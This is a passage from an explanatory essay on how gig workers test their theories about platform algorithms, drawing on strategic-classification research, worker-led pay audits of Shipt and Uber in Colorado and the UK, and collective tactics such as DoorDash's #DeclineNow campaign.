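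hours in each condition = 2.8² × 7 ÷ 1² ≈ 55

She needs 110 hours in total, or nearly three weeks of full-time driving, to test one suspicion about one habit.

Most drivers will have made up their minds long before that. Suppose a driver declines freely for one four-hour evening and gets 12 offers instead of her usual 16. If declining had no effect, she would still get 12 or fewer on about one evening in five. If she began the evening thinking it equally likely that declining cuts her average to 12 or leaves it at 16, getting 12 offers should make her about 63% confident that the penalty exists. Both figures assume that she knows her normal rate exactly and that nothing else was unusual about the evening.

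She might instead compare that evening with a single ordinary one. A test on two four-hour evenings has only about an 11% chance of detecting a real drop from 4 offers an hour to 3. In about a quarter of such pairs, the evening of refusals would bring at least as many offers as the ordinary one, and she could wrongly conclude that there was no penalty. Either mistake can cost her money.

Large effects are much easier to detect. If declining halved her offers to 2 an hour, she would need about 12 hours in each condition to detect the change. If it reduced them only to 3.5, she would need about 235. Testing alone, she might detect a severe penalty but will probably miss a mild one, even if it costs her a lot over a year.

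In practice she probably needs more hours than this, because offers bunch together when a concert ends or it starts to rain. If that doubles the variance, she needs twice as many hours. Theories about pay are even harder to test. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that pay at Uber had become less predictable.

Testing for more hours doesn't help if the two conditions differ in some other way. A driver who accepts everything on Fridays and declines on Tuesdays is mostly comparing Fridays with Tuesdays. Drivers also decline more when the offers are poor. If poor offers are common on slow nights, refusals and quiet spells will occur together even if neither causes the other. A driver could avoid this by tossing a coin before each shift to decide whether to be choosy, and keeping to the same area and hours. But on some nights she would then have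 to take jobs that lose money.

### Rules that change during the test

All of this assumes that the rule stays the same for three weeks. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* draws on 275 release notes for Uber's app from October 2016 to September 2023, or about one every nine days. The driver's 110 hours would probably span two updates. Many updates will have had nothing to do with how Uber assigns work, but a company can also change its rules on its own servers without updating the app.

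Platforms also experiment on workers. BlueSky Thinking's *Today's Gig Workers Are Subject to Endless Experimentation* summarises research by Rahman, Tim Weiss and Arvind Karunakaran on a platform they call QuickHire. Workers at first agreed to the platform's experiments and helped shape them. Later the platform concealed the experiments, and eventually it ran them constantly. A freelancer testing a theory there might have been in one of the platform's experiments at the same time, under a rule that did not apply to the colleague she compared notes with.

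When a platform personalises treatment, a test may also change how the platform treats the person running it. Kala (2025) describes how this could happen with pay. A driver who rejects many offers seems to need more money before she will accept one, and an algorithm could use that to set her future offers. If so, a week of declining offers would affect the following week too, and she could not treat that second week as a normal one for comparison. She could leave a gap between the two weeks, but she cannot know how long it should be.

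An economist can get round this by comparing groups of drivers. Uber replaced its fixed rates per mile and minute with algorithmic pay at different times in different markets between March and September 2022. Kala uses the difference in timing to compare drivers already on the new system with drivers still on the old one. If Uber personalises pay, the effect of the switch should vary with the preferences it could infer from each driver's history, particularly the offers they rejected. A driver on her own can't see what would have happened to her under the old system.

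### Learning the rule from other people's results

Instead of experimenting, a worker can look at what happened to other people. In 2021, two groups of computer scientists independently modelled this with examples such as loans, where applicants try to infer a lender's hidden rule from the experiences of people they know.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues consider a bank that approves or denies loans. Applicants can spend effort or money altering their details to look better, so the bank sets a higher bar. If the bank keeps its rule secret, each applicant estimates it from a sample of other people's applications and results, then changes her details just enough to pass under that estimate. The "price of opacity" is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their estimates, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule.

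A slight misunderstanding of a bank's cutoff can lead the bank to reject many applicants who would repay. Suppose everyone with a score of 60 or more would repay, and anyone can add up to 10 points and would find it worth the effort. The bank sets the cutoff at 70. If applicants know this, everyone who starts between 60 and 70 moves up to 70, and the bank makes no mistakes. If they think the cutoff is 68, only two points too low, they stop at 68, and the bank turns down everyone who started between 60 and 70. If they think it is 75, those who started below 65 decide it is out of reach and don't try.

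Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes in this way the enlargement set. They prove that the bank would accept all of them if it published the rule, and denies all of them if it doesn't. Secrecy sometimes helps the bank, because some of these people would not have repaid. But the people who would not have repaid can't outnumber the mistakes the bank would make under an open rule. So if the enlargement set is more than twice that number of mistakes, secrecy must make the bank less accurate. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), this was the first demonstration that a firm can make fewer errors by revealing its rule to people who adapt to it.

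The researchers also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. Keeping the rule secret lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points even when each had 4,096. With few examples, the lender denied about half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under an open rule.

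Prosper's records included a social network, so the researchers could simulate what users would have learned from their contacts and how they would have acted on it. In the simulation, one user would have got a loan on her true details, but the lender had denied all but one of her contacts. This gave her such a distorted idea of the rule that she altered her details and lost the loan. Another could have qualified with a manageable change, but had few contacts and wrongly concluded that it would be too hard. The researchers treated Prosper's own risk scores as the truth about who was creditworthy.

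Drivers swapping stories on a forum usually have less information than these imaginary applicants, who see other people's complete details along with the results. The model's advice to firms also applies less well to platforms than its warning about people with few contacts does, because the bank wants to classify people correctly, whereas a platform may care more about keeping pay low or drivers available.

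*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when groups learn about different parts of a rule. A decision-maker scores people by a weighted sum of features. People estimate the weights from their peers, but they can learn about a feature only if it varies among those peers. Couriers in Florence who all took Saturday evenings off, and knew only each other, could not discover from their own scores that Glovo rewarded high-demand hours. In the model, such a group puts no effort into the features it can't learn about.

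The decision-maker in this model wants people to actually improve, not just score better. Suppose three features have true weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn about the first and third, the other about the second and third, and changing any feature takes both groups the same effort. Using the true weights produces a total improvement of about 1.11. Weighting all three features equally produces about 1.15, because both groups then work harder on the feature they both know about. The most accurate rule therefore no longer produces the most improvement.

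Even this well-intentioned rule can leave one group worse off than before if changing takes different effort for each group. When the effort one group needs is a multiple of the other's, neither gets worse, but one may still gain much more. When both need the same effort, the researchers prove a limit on that gap, which depends on how differently the two groups see the rule. In their simulations with Taiwanese credit data, the gap was 0.34 between people aged 25 or under and older people, and 0.05 between groups with different levels of education. They chose the groups by guessing who learns from whom, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and don't measure real networks.

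*The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) compares naive people, who take a noisy signal about the rule at face value, with Bayesian people, who weigh it against what they already believed. If the driver who got 12 offers in an evening were naive, she would conclude that declining had cut her rate to 3 an hour, whereas if she were Bayesian, she would be 63% confident of it. Among Bayesian people, differences in outcome between groups with different costs are bounded, and are often smallest when the rule is partly rather than fully transparent. This isn't much of an argument for telling workers less, because groups can also have equal outcomes when they are all doing badly.

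## What pooled data confirms and corrects

By pooling their records, workers can test theories that none of them could test alone. Thirty drivers who each work four hours in one evening log 120 hours between them, enough to test a suspicion about declined jobs. One driver would need nearly three weeks to log that many. In a worker-led audit, workers pool records to study the algorithm that manages them, usually with a union or campaign group and a few researchers who can analyse the data. Audits of the American grocery-delivery company Shipt and of Uber in Colorado and the UK have confirmed some of what workers suspected and corrected the rest.

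### Finding a question that data can answer

An audit starts with a suspicion that many workers share, but it may be impossible to measure. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a drivers' union in Colorado had to change its question. In the summer of 2023, members told the researchers that platforms advertised bonuses and then deliberately kept drivers from meeting the conditions. Testing this would have required drivers to screenshot every offer in the 15 to 30 seconds before it expired, often while driving.

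An organiser suggested looking at the take rate instead, because passengers kept telling drivers that they had paid far more than the driver received. Calculating it required only two numbers for each trip, the passenger's price and the driver's pay. It was a good choice for a small union, though the union would learn nothing about the bonuses from it.

Until the spring of 2020, Shipt paid workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods, so a $50 order paid $8.75 before tips. It then began moving workers to an unpublished formula, which it described as fairer because the formula took account of things like driving distance and time in the store. Some workers said their pay had dropped. Since they knew the old formula, they could work out what each new order would have paid under it.

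Workers have many other theories they would like to check. In *Gig2Gether*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 16 Uber drivers, pet sitters and freelancers a data-sharing tool for a week. One driver hoped it would settle whether driving a Tesla brings in more tips, a question that keeps coming up on forums. A pet sitter wanted to know whether vets really get more repeat customers. The page for collective results did not yet contain real data, so the trial suggests that workers want to test their theories together but does not show that this tool would let them.

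### Screenshots, account links and legal requests

Shipt's app let workers look at their past orders but not export them. Organisers first collected screenshots and typed the figures into a spreadsheet, which took many hours. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe the Shipt Calculator, which they built to replace this manual work. Workers texted their screenshots to a phone number, and software read the figures.

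This required no cooperation from Shipt, but the software sometimes misread a number, turning a $16 order into a $6 one. The researchers therefore excluded orders whose figures did not add up, unusually large orders, and workers who had sent fewer than ten orders. That left 5,271 orders from 140 of the 201 workers who had contributed.

In Colorado, the researchers first proposed putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. Drivers objected that a passenger's complaint could get them deactivated. Instead, drivers linked their Uber accounts to the researchers' tool, FairFare, through Argyle, a company that retrieves people's payroll records. FairFare then copied their trip histories, including passengers' prices. Two of the researchers checked the figures by taking rides together, one as the driver and one as the passenger. The audit covers only Uber because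 Argyle's data from Lyft did not include passengers' prices.

Linking an account takes much less effort than sending screenshots, but it requires drivers to trust another company with their data. They may also worry about how the platform will react. One Uber driver left the Gig2Gether trial after the introductory session because they feared breaking Uber's rules.

For the British audit, the non-profit Worker Info Exchange made data access requests on drivers' behalf. These are legal demands for a copy of the data an organisation holds on a person. Binns and colleagues analysed the replies for 258 Uber drivers, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

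These records came straight from Uber's systems, but they were hard to use. The reply each driver received typically contained 40 to 45 files, and no trip number linked a payment to its trip, so the researchers matched them by time. They also found that the field for the passenger's fare did not seem to contain the fare between February 2022 and February 2023, so the audit has no take rates for that year.

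Tax records are another possible source. Drivers Union, a Seattle drivers' organisation, used them in *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) to calculate that the average amount Uber kept from each trip rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024. These averages can show a trend, but not how much Uber's cut varies from trip to trip.

### A higher average and a pay cut at Shipt

Calacci and Pentland counted an order as paid under the new formula if its pay differed from what the old formula would have given. For example, one worker received $14.00 for delivering $187.55 worth of goods, when the old formula would have paid $19.07. They found 3,119 such orders and compared the pay for each with what it would have been under the old formula.

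The average worker gained $0.57 per order under Shipt's new pay formula. Simply comparing average pay on the earlier and later orders would have shown a gain of $1.22, probably because the later orders were larger. But 41% of the workers earned less than they would have under the old formula, and half of those workers earned at least 10% less. Shipt had not announced any cut.

The same workers tended to lose every week, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. The researchers could not say why these workers lost, because apart from pay they knew only which state each person worked in, and that made no difference. Perhaps a formula based on time and distance pays less for a large order close to the store. Workers who usually did such orders would then lose week after week without Shipt having singled them out.

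Workers could also get their own results from the Calculator by texting "PAY". The reply gave a worker's average pay per order, the number of her orders that used the new formula, and what she would have earned if nothing had changed. These individual results mattered because a worker who believed that the new formula had cut her pay might be right, even if it had not cut pay for most of her colleagues.

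Organisers could export the pooled data for their campaign. In October 2020, Shipt workers in Birmingham, Alabama, went on strike and demanded to know how the algorithm set their pay. Calacci and Pentland did not measure how much the Calculator contributed to the strike. They acknowledge that no group of workers had yet used the tool without researchers' help.

### A smaller cut than Colorado drivers guessed

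The Colorado union recruited 45 drivers, and over 18 months the researchers collected records of 76,625 rides, some from as far back as 2017. Before showing drivers their results, FairFare asked them to guess Uber's average take rate. They guessed 55% and said 21% would be fair. The actual rate in this comparison was 33%, and the average over all rides was 30%.

The drivers were right that Uber kept more than they thought fair, but they greatly overestimated how much. The researchers had also left out rides on which Uber lost money, so the true average was lower still. One likely reason for the overestimate is that drivers heard about fares from passengers, who have little reason to mention a bargain. Several drivers recalled angry passengers complaining about the price. Drivers could also have heard about extreme cases, since *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* (Schwarz,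 2025) reports take rates ranging from 10% on some rides to 80% on a few.

The rate also changed over time, peaking at about 44% around 2021–22 and falling to about 24% in 2024 before rising again. A driver who started in 2021 and one who started in 2024 could therefore have had quite different ideas of Uber's usual cut, both based on accurate figures.

The organisers found the extreme rides more useful than the average. They were campaigning for a state transparency law after a similar bill failed in 2023. They believed legislators had trusted the platforms' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite data. Rides on which Uber kept 80% or more supported drivers' stories about unfair pay. When the figures did not support their arguments, as with the gap between the guessed and actual take rates, organisers looked for other data that would. That is understandable in a campaign, but it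 means that many people who hold a theory may not hear that an audit has corrected it.

Colorado's governor signed the bill in June 2024. Since February 2025, platforms have had to show drivers, after each ride, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. It is hard to tell how much FairFare helped, because the evidence comes from an interview with two of the union's organisers, who were mostly uncritical, and one of the researchers worked part-time for the union. In the 2025 paper's abstract, organisers credit FairFare with helping to influence the bill's language and passage. *FairFare* (2026), the journal version, mentions only an influence on "state-level advocacy" in its abstract, which is easier to defend.

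Drivers have since used FairFare to support individual claims. In Seattle, a driver whom a platform has wrongly deactivated can claim compensation, but she must show her daily earnings for the 12 weeks before the deactivation, which FairFare can print out. By December 2025, the tool held data on four million rides from more than a thousand accounts, according to Schwarz.

### What British drivers suspected about Uber

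Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and across the rest of the UK by that summer. Before this change, it took a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. Afterwards, the passenger's price and the driver's pay could vary independently, and Uber stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid.

A few months later, a researcher and an organiser held a workshop with 15 drivers, who explained what they thought was happening. Binns and colleagues used these suspicions to design their analysis.

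| What drivers suspected | How the audit tested it | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Uber takes more than 25% | Compared the passenger's fare with the driver's pay on each trip | Mean still 25%, but median 29%, and more than 50% on some trips |
| Hourly pay is falling | Compared the years before and after February 2023, adjusting for inflation | Down from £22.20 to £19.06, counting all time available for work |
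| Drivers wait longer for jobs | Measured time on the app without a job | Waiting time rose, and in most months since 2023 it exceeded time with passengers |
| Declining jobs brings fewer offers | Compared acceptance rates of drivers whose pay fell with those of other drivers | Slightly higher rates among drivers whose pay held up, which is weak evidence |

The drivers were partly right about Uber's take rate. One driver, who earned £32 for a trip, asked the passenger and learned that the fare was £64. Uber did take cuts of that size, but on some other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, and these losses kept the mean cut at 25%. For slightly more than half the drivers, the average cut was above 25%.

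Most of the fall in hourly pay came from drivers spending more of their time waiting for jobs. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a job until the passenger gets out. On that definition, hourly pay fell by 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. It fell by 14% when the researchers also counted the time drivers spent available for work, which an employment tribunal had ruled was working time. Dividing one set of figures by the other suggests that drivers had a job for about 60% of their time on the app before the change and 53% after it. The pay figures don't allow for fuel, insurance or other costs.

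New drivers joined during the period, which could have distorted the comparison, so Binns and colleagues looked separately at 114 drivers who had worked throughout both years. Average hourly pay for this group fell from £18.52 to £17.07 (apparently not adjusted for inflation), and 93 of the 114 were worse off.

Drivers at the workshop believed that waits had grown longer because Uber had recruited too many people, and one spoke of "10,000 new drivers on the road". Another pointed out that extra drivers cost Uber nothing while they wait. The theory is plausible, but the audit could not test it, because data from 258 drivers does not show how many others were working. A fall in passenger numbers would also have made waits longer.

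The evidence on acceptance rates is much weaker. One driver described declining two jobs, getting no more offers, and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The audit found that drivers whose pay had held up tended to accept slightly more of their offers than drivers whose pay had fallen, but it did not test whether declining jobs leads to fewer offers. The difference could arise without a penalty, because drivers who accept more jobs usually spend less time waiting, and drivers who get better offers have more reason to accept them.

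A better test would compare a driver's wait for her next offer after declining a job with her own wait after finishing one, in similar places and at similar times of day. If the records include the time of every offer, pooled data could provide thousands of such comparisons. Even then, researchers would have to allow for drivers declining more often on slow nights.

### How a correct average can mislead

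Suppose Uber charges three passengers £10, £20 and £60. It keeps nothing from the £10 fare, 25% of the £20 fare and 50% of the £60 fare. Averaged across the three trips, its cut is 25%, the same as under the old fixed commission. But it keeps £35 of the £90 passengers paid, or 39%, compared with £22.50 under the fixed commission.

Both percentages are correct, and they differ even when people agree on which fees and discounts to count. The 25% average gives the £10 trip as much weight as the £60 one. A driver who wants to know how much of the passengers' money reaches drivers needs the 39% figure.

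In the Colorado data, individual take rates on rides with surge pricing averaged 31%. Dividing the average fee on those rides ($10.38) by the average price without tips ($27.28) gives 38%.

In the UK, Uber's earnings for each hour a driver spent on a job rose by 38%, although its mean cut stayed at 25%. After paying the driver, it kept an average of £8.47 an hour between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Binns and colleagues do not mention adjusting these figures for inflation, which would reduce the increase. They attribute the increase to Uber taking its biggest cuts from the most expensive trips, as in the three-trip example.

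University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025) quotes Binns as saying that the more the customer pays, "the less the driver actually earns per minute". This claim needs more caution. The audit supports it by grouping trips by Uber's cut, and trips with a bigger cut had higher fares per minute and lower driver pay per minute.

Grouping trips by Uber's cut can produce that pattern even if fares and pay are unrelated. Suppose four trips of the same length cover every combination of a fare of £1 or £2 a minute and driver pay of 60p or 80p a minute. Uber's cut is largest, at 70%, on the trip with the higher fare and lower pay, and smallest, at 20%, on the trip with the lower fare and higher pay. Yet drivers earn the same on average at either fare. To find out whether expensive trips pay drivers less, the researchers would need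 to group trips by fare.

### Can drivers still predict their pay?

Drivers at the workshops also complained that their pay had become unpredictable. Over the years, a driver learns roughly what a trip of a given length and time of day should pay. Binns and colleagues tested how far such knowledge remained useful under dynamic pricing. They trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 details of each trip, including its distance and duration, and then used the models to predict pay in later years. They treat the models' accuracy as an upper bound on how well drivers could predict their pay, because a driver can learn only from her own trips, while the models had everyone's.

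They measured accuracy with R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average pay every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips. One trained on 2022 trips scored about −54 on 2023 trips, so its squared errors were about 55 times as large as those from guessing the average. But a model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips. Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing may have made drivers' existing knowledge useless, but that drivers might gradually rebuild it if the system stays the same.

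The second half of that conclusion is more convincing than the first. A score of −54 can't really be an upper bound on drivers' knowledge, because a driver whose guesses were that bad could do much better by guessing the average. Some much older models also did well. One trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on trips from 2023 and 0.83 on trips from 2024. If dynamic pricing had completely changed how pay depended on the details of a trip, that model should have failed too.

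Uber's files may have caused part of the failure. The meaning of the fare field changed in February 2022 and changed back a year later. If that field was one of the 60 details, a model trained on trips from 2022 would have learned a relationship that no longer held in 2023. Models trained and tested on trips from 2023 scored 0.86, so pay still followed a pattern that year. It is less clear how much of that pattern was new to experienced drivers.

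Drivers also need to predict more than the pay for a known trip. To decide whether to work on a Tuesday evening, a driver has to know which trips she will be offered and how long she will wait between them.

### Who took part, and what else changed

The British audit's 258 drivers are a small fraction of the roughly 100,000 who drive for Uber in the UK. They had all signed up with a group that campaigns against Uber's practices, so they may have had more problems than most. They were also younger, with about 58% under 40, compared with 32% of all private-hire drivers licensed in London.

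A large number of trips doesn't make up for a small number of drivers. The Colorado rides came from only 45 drivers, so the data can be very precise about Uber's commission from those drivers and still be wrong about everyone else. Even if the 140 Shipt workers had been a random sample, the share of Shipt's whole workforce whose pay was cut could easily have been anywhere from 33% to 49%.

The effects of dynamic pricing are also hard to separate from everything else that happened in 2023. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may all have changed, and drivers may have changed how they worked in response to the new system. Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate its effect on pay, waiting or predictability. Unlike Kala's study in the United States, theirs had no comparison group of similar drivers still on the old system. The take rate is an exception, because it could not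 have varied from trip to trip under a fixed commission. The Shipt audit also avoids much of this problem by comparing two formulas for the same order.

Uber disputes claims that its British drivers are earning less. It told TaxiPoint that it did not recognise Worker Info Exchange's estimates of how much drivers had lost, and that drivers had taken home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before. Both sides' figures could be right, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer hours.

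### Effects, causes and motives

In these audits, workers were usually right about what was happening to them and whether it was getting better or worse. British drivers correctly believed that hourly pay had fallen, that waits had grown longer and that Uber often took more than a quarter of the fare. Workers can observe such effects directly, at least in their own work. They were less reliable in judging how large an effect was, as the Colorado drivers' guesses show, and whether others had experienced it.

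The audits could not settle most of the workers' theories about how the software produces these effects. Calacci and Pentland could identify the Shipt workers who lost money every week, but not which part of the formula was responsible. British drivers still don't know whether Uber penalises them for declining jobs.

A platform's intentions are even harder to establish. One driver at the British workshop said of Uber, "They want to hide how much commission they are taking from you." The company did remove passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports, but the trip data does not show why. The company's own statements can be more informative. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors in February 2024 about the "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences".

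This makes it more plausible that Uber uses what it knows about a driver to decide what to offer her. It does not show that two drivers would get different pay for the same trip, and Uber has said that it does not personalise fares. Its software could use what it knows about drivers to choose who sees a trip, but pay any driver the same for it.

Worker Info Exchange is now trying to settle the matter in court. In November 2025 it formally demanded that Uber stop using dynamic pay, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Invitation* (2025). A collective claim under Dutch law followed in September 2026, alleging that Uber unlawfully uses profiling to set pay and allocate work. The claim concerns about 241,000 drivers, according to Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations,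 MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK* (2026) reports. The drivers' trip records can show what Uber paid each of them, but not what it would have offered another driver for the same trip.

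## When wrong theories harm workers and when they help them resist

Audits have not settled whether Uber penalises drivers for declining jobs, but drivers have only seconds to decide on each one, and many accept to be safe. *Pacifying the Algorithm* (Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch, 2020), which studies freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, calls this kind of caution anticipatory compliance, meaning that workers obey a rule because they assume the algorithm enforces it. Some of the mechanisms that freelancers on these platforms comply with may exist only in their theories.

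A mistaken theory can cost a worker money or put her in danger. But some campaigns for better pay have been based on guesses about the algorithm, and a campaign can succeed even if the guess is wrong.

### Taking trips that feel unsafe

For *Rideshare Transparency*, Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine Uber and Lyft drivers in the north-eastern United States in late 2023 and asked them to mark up printed screenshots of the apps. One woman was reluctant to go to certain neighbourhoods late at night, but said she would not cancel a trip because she was trying not to damage her rating. Another driver stayed polite to unruly passengers in case they gave her a low score. A third had set the app to accept every request automatically, because missing a request while driving would lower his acceptance rate. As a result, he sometimes drove a long way for very little money.

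The drivers had some grounds, but no proof, for believing that these figures affected which trips they got. Uber sorts drivers into reward tiers based partly on acceptance and cancellation rates, and one driver said that drivers in lower tiers saw less about where a trip was going. If so, a driver who turns down trips for her own safety could lose the information she needs to pick out the safe ones, though she can't tell whether one cancellation would make any difference.

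Ratings may also put more pressure on some drivers than on others. A Black driver told the researchers that some passengers gave drivers bad ratings because of the drivers' race or background. A driver who expects such ratings has more reason to avoid any others, even by putting up with a passenger who frightens him.

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues also used a language model to sort complaints from about 1.4 million comments on Reddit forums for drivers. Of 31,340 complaints about missing or misleading information, 2,765 were about how the algorithm assigned rides and determined earnings, and 909 were about dangerous multitasking or being sent to unsafe areas. These counts are rough. When two researchers read a sample, they identified only 55% of the concerns the model had extracted from it.

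### Why cautious drivers stay cautious

Suppose a driver gets an offer that will leave her £3 worse off after paying for fuel. She has heard that declining jobs can lead to a suspension, which would cost her £200. Since 1.5% of £200 is £3, she should accept the job if she thinks declining it is more than 1.5% likely to get her suspended. She can therefore be right to act on the rumour even if she believes it is almost certainly false.

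If it is false, her caution is expensive. Accepting ten such jobs a week for 48 weeks would cost her £1,440.

If a single refusal could show whether the rule exists, it would be worth trying one. Suppose she puts the chance of a suspension at 5%. Declining one job costs her £10 on average and saves her £3, so the experiment costs £7. If nothing happens, she knows that the rule doesn't exist and saves £3 on every bad job from then on. The experiment would be worthwhile if she expected at least three more bad jobs.

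But a platform might suspend people only occasionally. Suppose that, if the rule exists, each refusal has a 10% chance of triggering a suspension, and that she initially thinks the rule is as likely to exist as not. Her first refusal then has a 5% chance of costing her £200. She would need 17 refusals without a suspension to bring the chance for the next one below 1.5%. If the rule does exist, there is an 83% chance that at least one of those 17 refusals will get her suspended, so a driver who can't afford to lose £200 will not start testing it.

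Accepting every job doesn't show the driver whether declining some would get her suspended. She is never suspended, but that would be true whether her caution was protecting her or there was nothing to fear. Other drivers' stories may not help much either, because a driver who loses an account after declining jobs has a reason to post about it, while one who declines jobs and notices no change probably doesn't.

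The calculation also assumes that a bad job costs only a little money. For the woman who was reluctant to drive in certain neighbourhoods at night, a trip there carries a small risk of assault, so accepting it could be a mistake even if the penalty is real.

### Rejecting the platform's advice

Drivers can also lose money by trusting their own theories too much. *Algorithm Aversion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports a large field study of how drivers on a large Asian ridesharing platform responded to an algorithm that recommended where to go next. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation if it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time, or with what other drivers were doing.

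Drivers often have little experience of any one place at a given time of day. Suppose a driver who arrives at a railway station on a Thursday evening has a 70% chance of quickly finding a passenger. About one in five drivers who tried it three times would fail at least twice, and might well give up on a good spot. Following other drivers is not much safer, because they may be following each other.

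Still, a driver who ignores the advice isn't necessarily wrong. The algorithm was meant to make the whole system more efficient, and Liu and colleagues point out that this can conflict with what is best for the individual driver. For example, it might send her to a quiet suburb so that passengers there wait five minutes instead of fifteen, while she could wait half an hour for a short trip. To tell whether drivers lose by ignoring recommendations, you would have to compare their earnings when they follow them and when they don't, in similar conditions. To decide whether to trust a recommendation, a driver needs to know whom it is meant to benefit as well as where the passengers are.

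### The theory behind #DeclineNow

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who delivered food for DoorDash in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, started the #DeclineNow campaign after noticing that when one driver declined an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more money. In October 2019 they created a Facebook group that urged drivers to reject any delivery that paid less than $7. When Bloomberg News published *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), the group had 40,000 members and DoorDash's minimum was $3.

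In its main post, quoted in Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*, the group said that declining a low offer "forces the algorithm to raise the base pay" for the next driver. The driver who declines usually gets nothing from that order, but she gains when she is offered one that others have declined.

DoorDash told Bloomberg News that drivers were always free to reject orders, but that coordinated declining slowed deliveries down. It also encouraged drivers to accept at least 70% of offers, and doing so counted towards "Top Dasher" status. Levy rejected about 99%. During a later strike, DoorDash said that base pay depended on an order's estimated time, distance and "desirability", according to KQED's *Why Some DoorDash Drivers Are on Strike*. Orders that many drivers decline are presumably less desirable, so DoorDash's description is consistent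 with the group's theory, but it doesn't confirm that each refusal adds to the pay.

Vice reports a test that drivers organised themselves. Drivers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour (68 cents a mile), while those who declined low offers earned $21.15 an hour ($1.26 a mile). Deducting costs at 57.5 cents a mile, the US tax authority's standard rate at the time, would widen the gap, leaving the first group with about $1.90 an hour and the second with about $11.50.

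Each group drove for only a little over nine hours. The test is also better evidence about the effect of choosing orders than about whether drivers can change what orders pay, since a selective driver would earn more even if the app never raised an offer.

### When refusing together pays

The group's theory is specific enough to turn into a simple model. Suppose every order starts at $4, each refusal adds 25 cents, and the app always picks one of the free drivers at random. Members of the group refuse anything below $7, so drivers must refuse an order 12 times in a row before a member will take it. Other drivers accept any order they are offered. Sixty orders come in each hour and each takes half an hour to deliver, which is enough work to keep 30 drivers busy.

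The table shows average hourly pay in this model, before tips and costs.

| Drivers at work | Members among them | Pay with no campaign | Members' pay | Other drivers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | $8.00 | $14.00 | $8.00 |
| 60 | 30 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $8.60 |
| 60 | 54 | $4.00 | $6.30 | $10.00 |

With only 20 drivers, there is more work than they can do. Anyone who finishes a delivery is the only free driver, so when a member refuses an order, it comes straight back to her with another 25 cents added. She does as many deliveries as before and gets $7 for each.

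If 30 of the 60 drivers are members, the 30 non-members could handle all the orders by themselves. They take about 86% of the orders, at an average of $5 each, because members' refusals have pushed up the price. Members spend most of the hour waiting. Average pay across all 60 drivers rises by about a third, but members earn half what they did before.

When 54 of the 60 drivers are members, the members do better than they would without a campaign. The six who accept everything do better still, so each member has a reason to quietly join them. This helps explain why #DeclineNow was so strict. Its moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 minimum, and called a suspension "a trip to the dungeon". Josie Lindström, a former moderator, told Bloomberg News, "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work". In the model, that is nearly true where there are too many drivers and false where there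 are too few. The law professor Veena Dubal said that shaming might have contributed to whatever success the group had.

The company can also recruit more drivers. Dubal said it pays bonuses to attract new ones, who don't know about the campaign and accept low offers. Lindsey Cameron, a management professor who has driven for Uber, told Marketplace that the tactic could work in a small area like the Lehigh Valley, which had few drivers. But she said the company might bring in more drivers or stop offering orders above $7. In the model, recruiting moves a town from the first row of the table towards the second.

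A single threshold also suits some drivers better than others. Amy Lee, a DoorDash driver near Dallas who ran a website about gig work, objected that pay, running costs and the number of orders varied from place to place. A member in a town where $7 orders are rare could follow the rule and earn almost nothing.

Sometimes an app offers a refused delivery to the same courier again, and then the courier can gain by refusing alone. James Farrar, the founder of Worker Info Exchange, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Deliveroo had raised its offer for one delivery by £3.16, from £6.04 to £9.20, while he refused it for 90 minutes.

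### Right about the shortage, wrong about the software

Groups of workers have also pushed up pay by logging off together. Dasgupta et al. describe food couriers in one area going offline until the app detects a shortage and raises its fees, then logging back on to collect them. Uber drivers have used the same tactic to trigger surge pricing, including at Reagan National Airport near Washington. It suits airports because drivers wait in the same place and know roughly when passengers will arrive.

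Drivers who log off to raise the price may think the app counts the available cars, but it could be responding to the number of unanswered requests or to passengers' waiting times. If enough drivers log off, all of these will change, so the price may rise whichever one the app uses. DoorDash might also raise an offer because an order is running late, not because of the number of refusals. Members of #DeclineNow would then be wrong about the mechanism, but their refusals would still raise offers by making orders late.

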